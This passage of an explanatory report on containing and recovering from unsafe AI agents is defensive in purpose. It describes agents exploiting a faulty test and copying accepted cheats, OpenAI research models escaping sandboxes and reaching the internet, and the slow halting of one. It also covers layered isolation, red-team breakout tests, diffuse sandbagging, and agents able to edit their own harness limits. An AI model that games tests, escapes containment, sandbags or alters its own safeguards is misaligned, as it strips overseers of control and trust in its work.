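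The last two rows of the table are more encouraging for rollback. Much of the tendency to cheat again seems to have come from the conversation, since it mostly disappeared when a fresh agent started from notes. So a restore can remove a bad disposition that the agent picked up during the run, though not one that came from training. A full rollback would delete the rejected cheat from the shared record. Vaid didn't test this and lists it as a question for future work.

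However, deleting everything can hurt performance. When the harness restored AgentRewind's agents without a note about what had failed, they did worse than agents that never went back. One compromise would be a note that identifies the failed requirement but leaves out the code, though its wording and position would need testing. In Vaid's teams, when the record had no labels, an honest agent's group chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. A note in the record itself, above the honest agent's own code, made almost no difference when the record showed the cheat as accepted (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note).

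The timing of the check mattered as much. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. This supports checking work before it is committed, because other agents took the approval of a bad result as permission to cheat.

Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With the same kind of record, one model nearly always broke the rule and another never did, so the recovery system does not explain the second model's honesty. The experiment is also a mild case of unsafe behaviour, because the agents were exploiting a faulty test rather than trying to deceive their overseers about something important.

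### Isolation and halting at OpenAI

In the more serious July incident, one of OpenAI's research models got past the barriers around a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what the company changed afterwards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

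OpenAI now runs training behind several barriers. One limits what the model can do in its workspace, another separates the workspace from the underlying computer, and a third cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet. OpenAI also monitors everything its most capable research models produce. According to 日本時事新聞, the company says that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm.

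OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these teams found weaknesses in hardened virtual machines, in the barrier to the internet and in the separation between tasks. Such tests are much better evidence than a design document. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI didn't claim its barriers were impossible to breach. A model that didn't try its hardest would also make a barrier look stronger than it is.

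If the barriers fail, the next defence is to halt the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, output from the most capable research models also stops. This resembles Schneider's fail-stop processor, except that the processor halts before a wrong result becomes visible, while the model halts after somebody has noticed a problem.

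An incident in September 2026 shows why a company has to test its ability to halt an agent. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to resume training that model, a stronger step than restoring it to an earlier point.

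The time an agent has to do damage is the sum of three delays:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

If a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement in September, the agent would still have had nearly 16 minutes to act. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 35-second halt would have come too late even if someone had decided on it immediately. The comparison is rough because Control Room governs research models inside OpenAI, while the PocketOS agent was a commercial coding tool with access to a customer's live data, and a single request did all the damage. Still, for any agent, a halt can cut short a long harmful run, but the harm from one irreversible action has to be limited before the action takes effect.

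Isolation also becomes less useful as agents start doing real work. When OpenAI's staff use a new model at work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and at that stage it relies more on alignment, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous requests. A billing agent likewise can't charge anyone without reaching the payment service. Containment for working agents has to come mostly from limits on what they can do to the systems they reach.

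The record so far justifies some caution about all of these defences. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped testing environments. That count doesn't give a failure rate, for the same reason that stories of deleted databases don't.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

If safeguards like these already contained unsafe agents, assessments of the most capable models should attribute much of the models' safety to them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models, meaning aims that differ from what the developers intended, was unlikely. It argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models, so the distinction that matters for undoing an agent's actions also matters here.

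Anthropic's conclusions in the report also vary by fault. It concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" where misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be where misalignment is unknown and pervasive. As in the table of faults, the same defences are expected to protect less when the fault affects more of the agent's behaviour. Anthropic separately considers diffuse sandbagging, a reversible threat in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could across many tasks. Undo is a poor remedy because there is no single bad action to reverse.

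Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company withheld from the public version.

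METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that there were no redactions and that the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. They were also judging one company's defences against catastrophe, and a payment cap can be fully effective without contributing anything to such an assessment.

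If risk is low because models can't yet do much harm undetected, it may rise as they become able to complete longer and harder tasks. A company that has seen no serious harm from its agents can't conclude that its recovery system would contain a more capable agent.

### Parts that can serve both purposes

A recovery mechanism can also contain an unsafe agent if it works without the agent's cooperation and even when the agent tries to defeat it. Caps on spending, narrow credentials, staged effects, delayed deletion and independent backups can all do this. Retries, rollback notes and an agent's checks on its own work can't, because they depend on the agent using them honestly. Voting among copies of the agent can block a harmful action if only one copy proposes it, but not if the copies share the same fault.

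First, something other than the agent has to enforce the limit. An instruction not to charge more than $500 a day is part of the model's input, and hostile text elsewhere in that input can lead the model to ignore it. The same limit in the payment service applies to every request, whatever the model has read. The harness is a better place for a limit than the prompt, but only if the agent can't edit the harness. Coding agents often work on the machine that runs their own harness, so they may be able to change a limit set there.

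The agent must also lack permission to change the safeguards themselves. If the billing agent's credential lets it raise its own cap, shorten the deletion delay or delete old checkpoints, these safeguards protect only against accidents. The same applies to access the agent can get indirectly, such as through a password in a file it can read. A limit should cover every route to an effect, because an agent with no bad intention may still use an unprotected route when the usual one returns an error.

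Disclosure needs a different approach because nothing can fully offset it. The most dependable protection is to withhold the secret from the agent. The billing agent doesn't need card numbers if the payment service stores them and accepts a customer reference instead. The agent then can't reveal them, whether by writing a careless summary email or by following a planted instruction. Like all strict limits, this also makes some tasks impossible for the agent, so a company has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost work.

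Finally, staff have to test whether each limit blocks deliberate misuse as well as helping them repair mistakes. Besides the ordinary restore drill, which checks that a backup loads, they need a containment drill to find out what somebody with the agent's credentials could do to that backup. They can do this without a malicious model by running a short script with the agent's permissions in a copy of the billing system. The script tries to make a charge over the cap, delete a backup and change the deletion delay. All three attempts should fail, and the halt should stop the script even when the program that normally sends the halt order is down.
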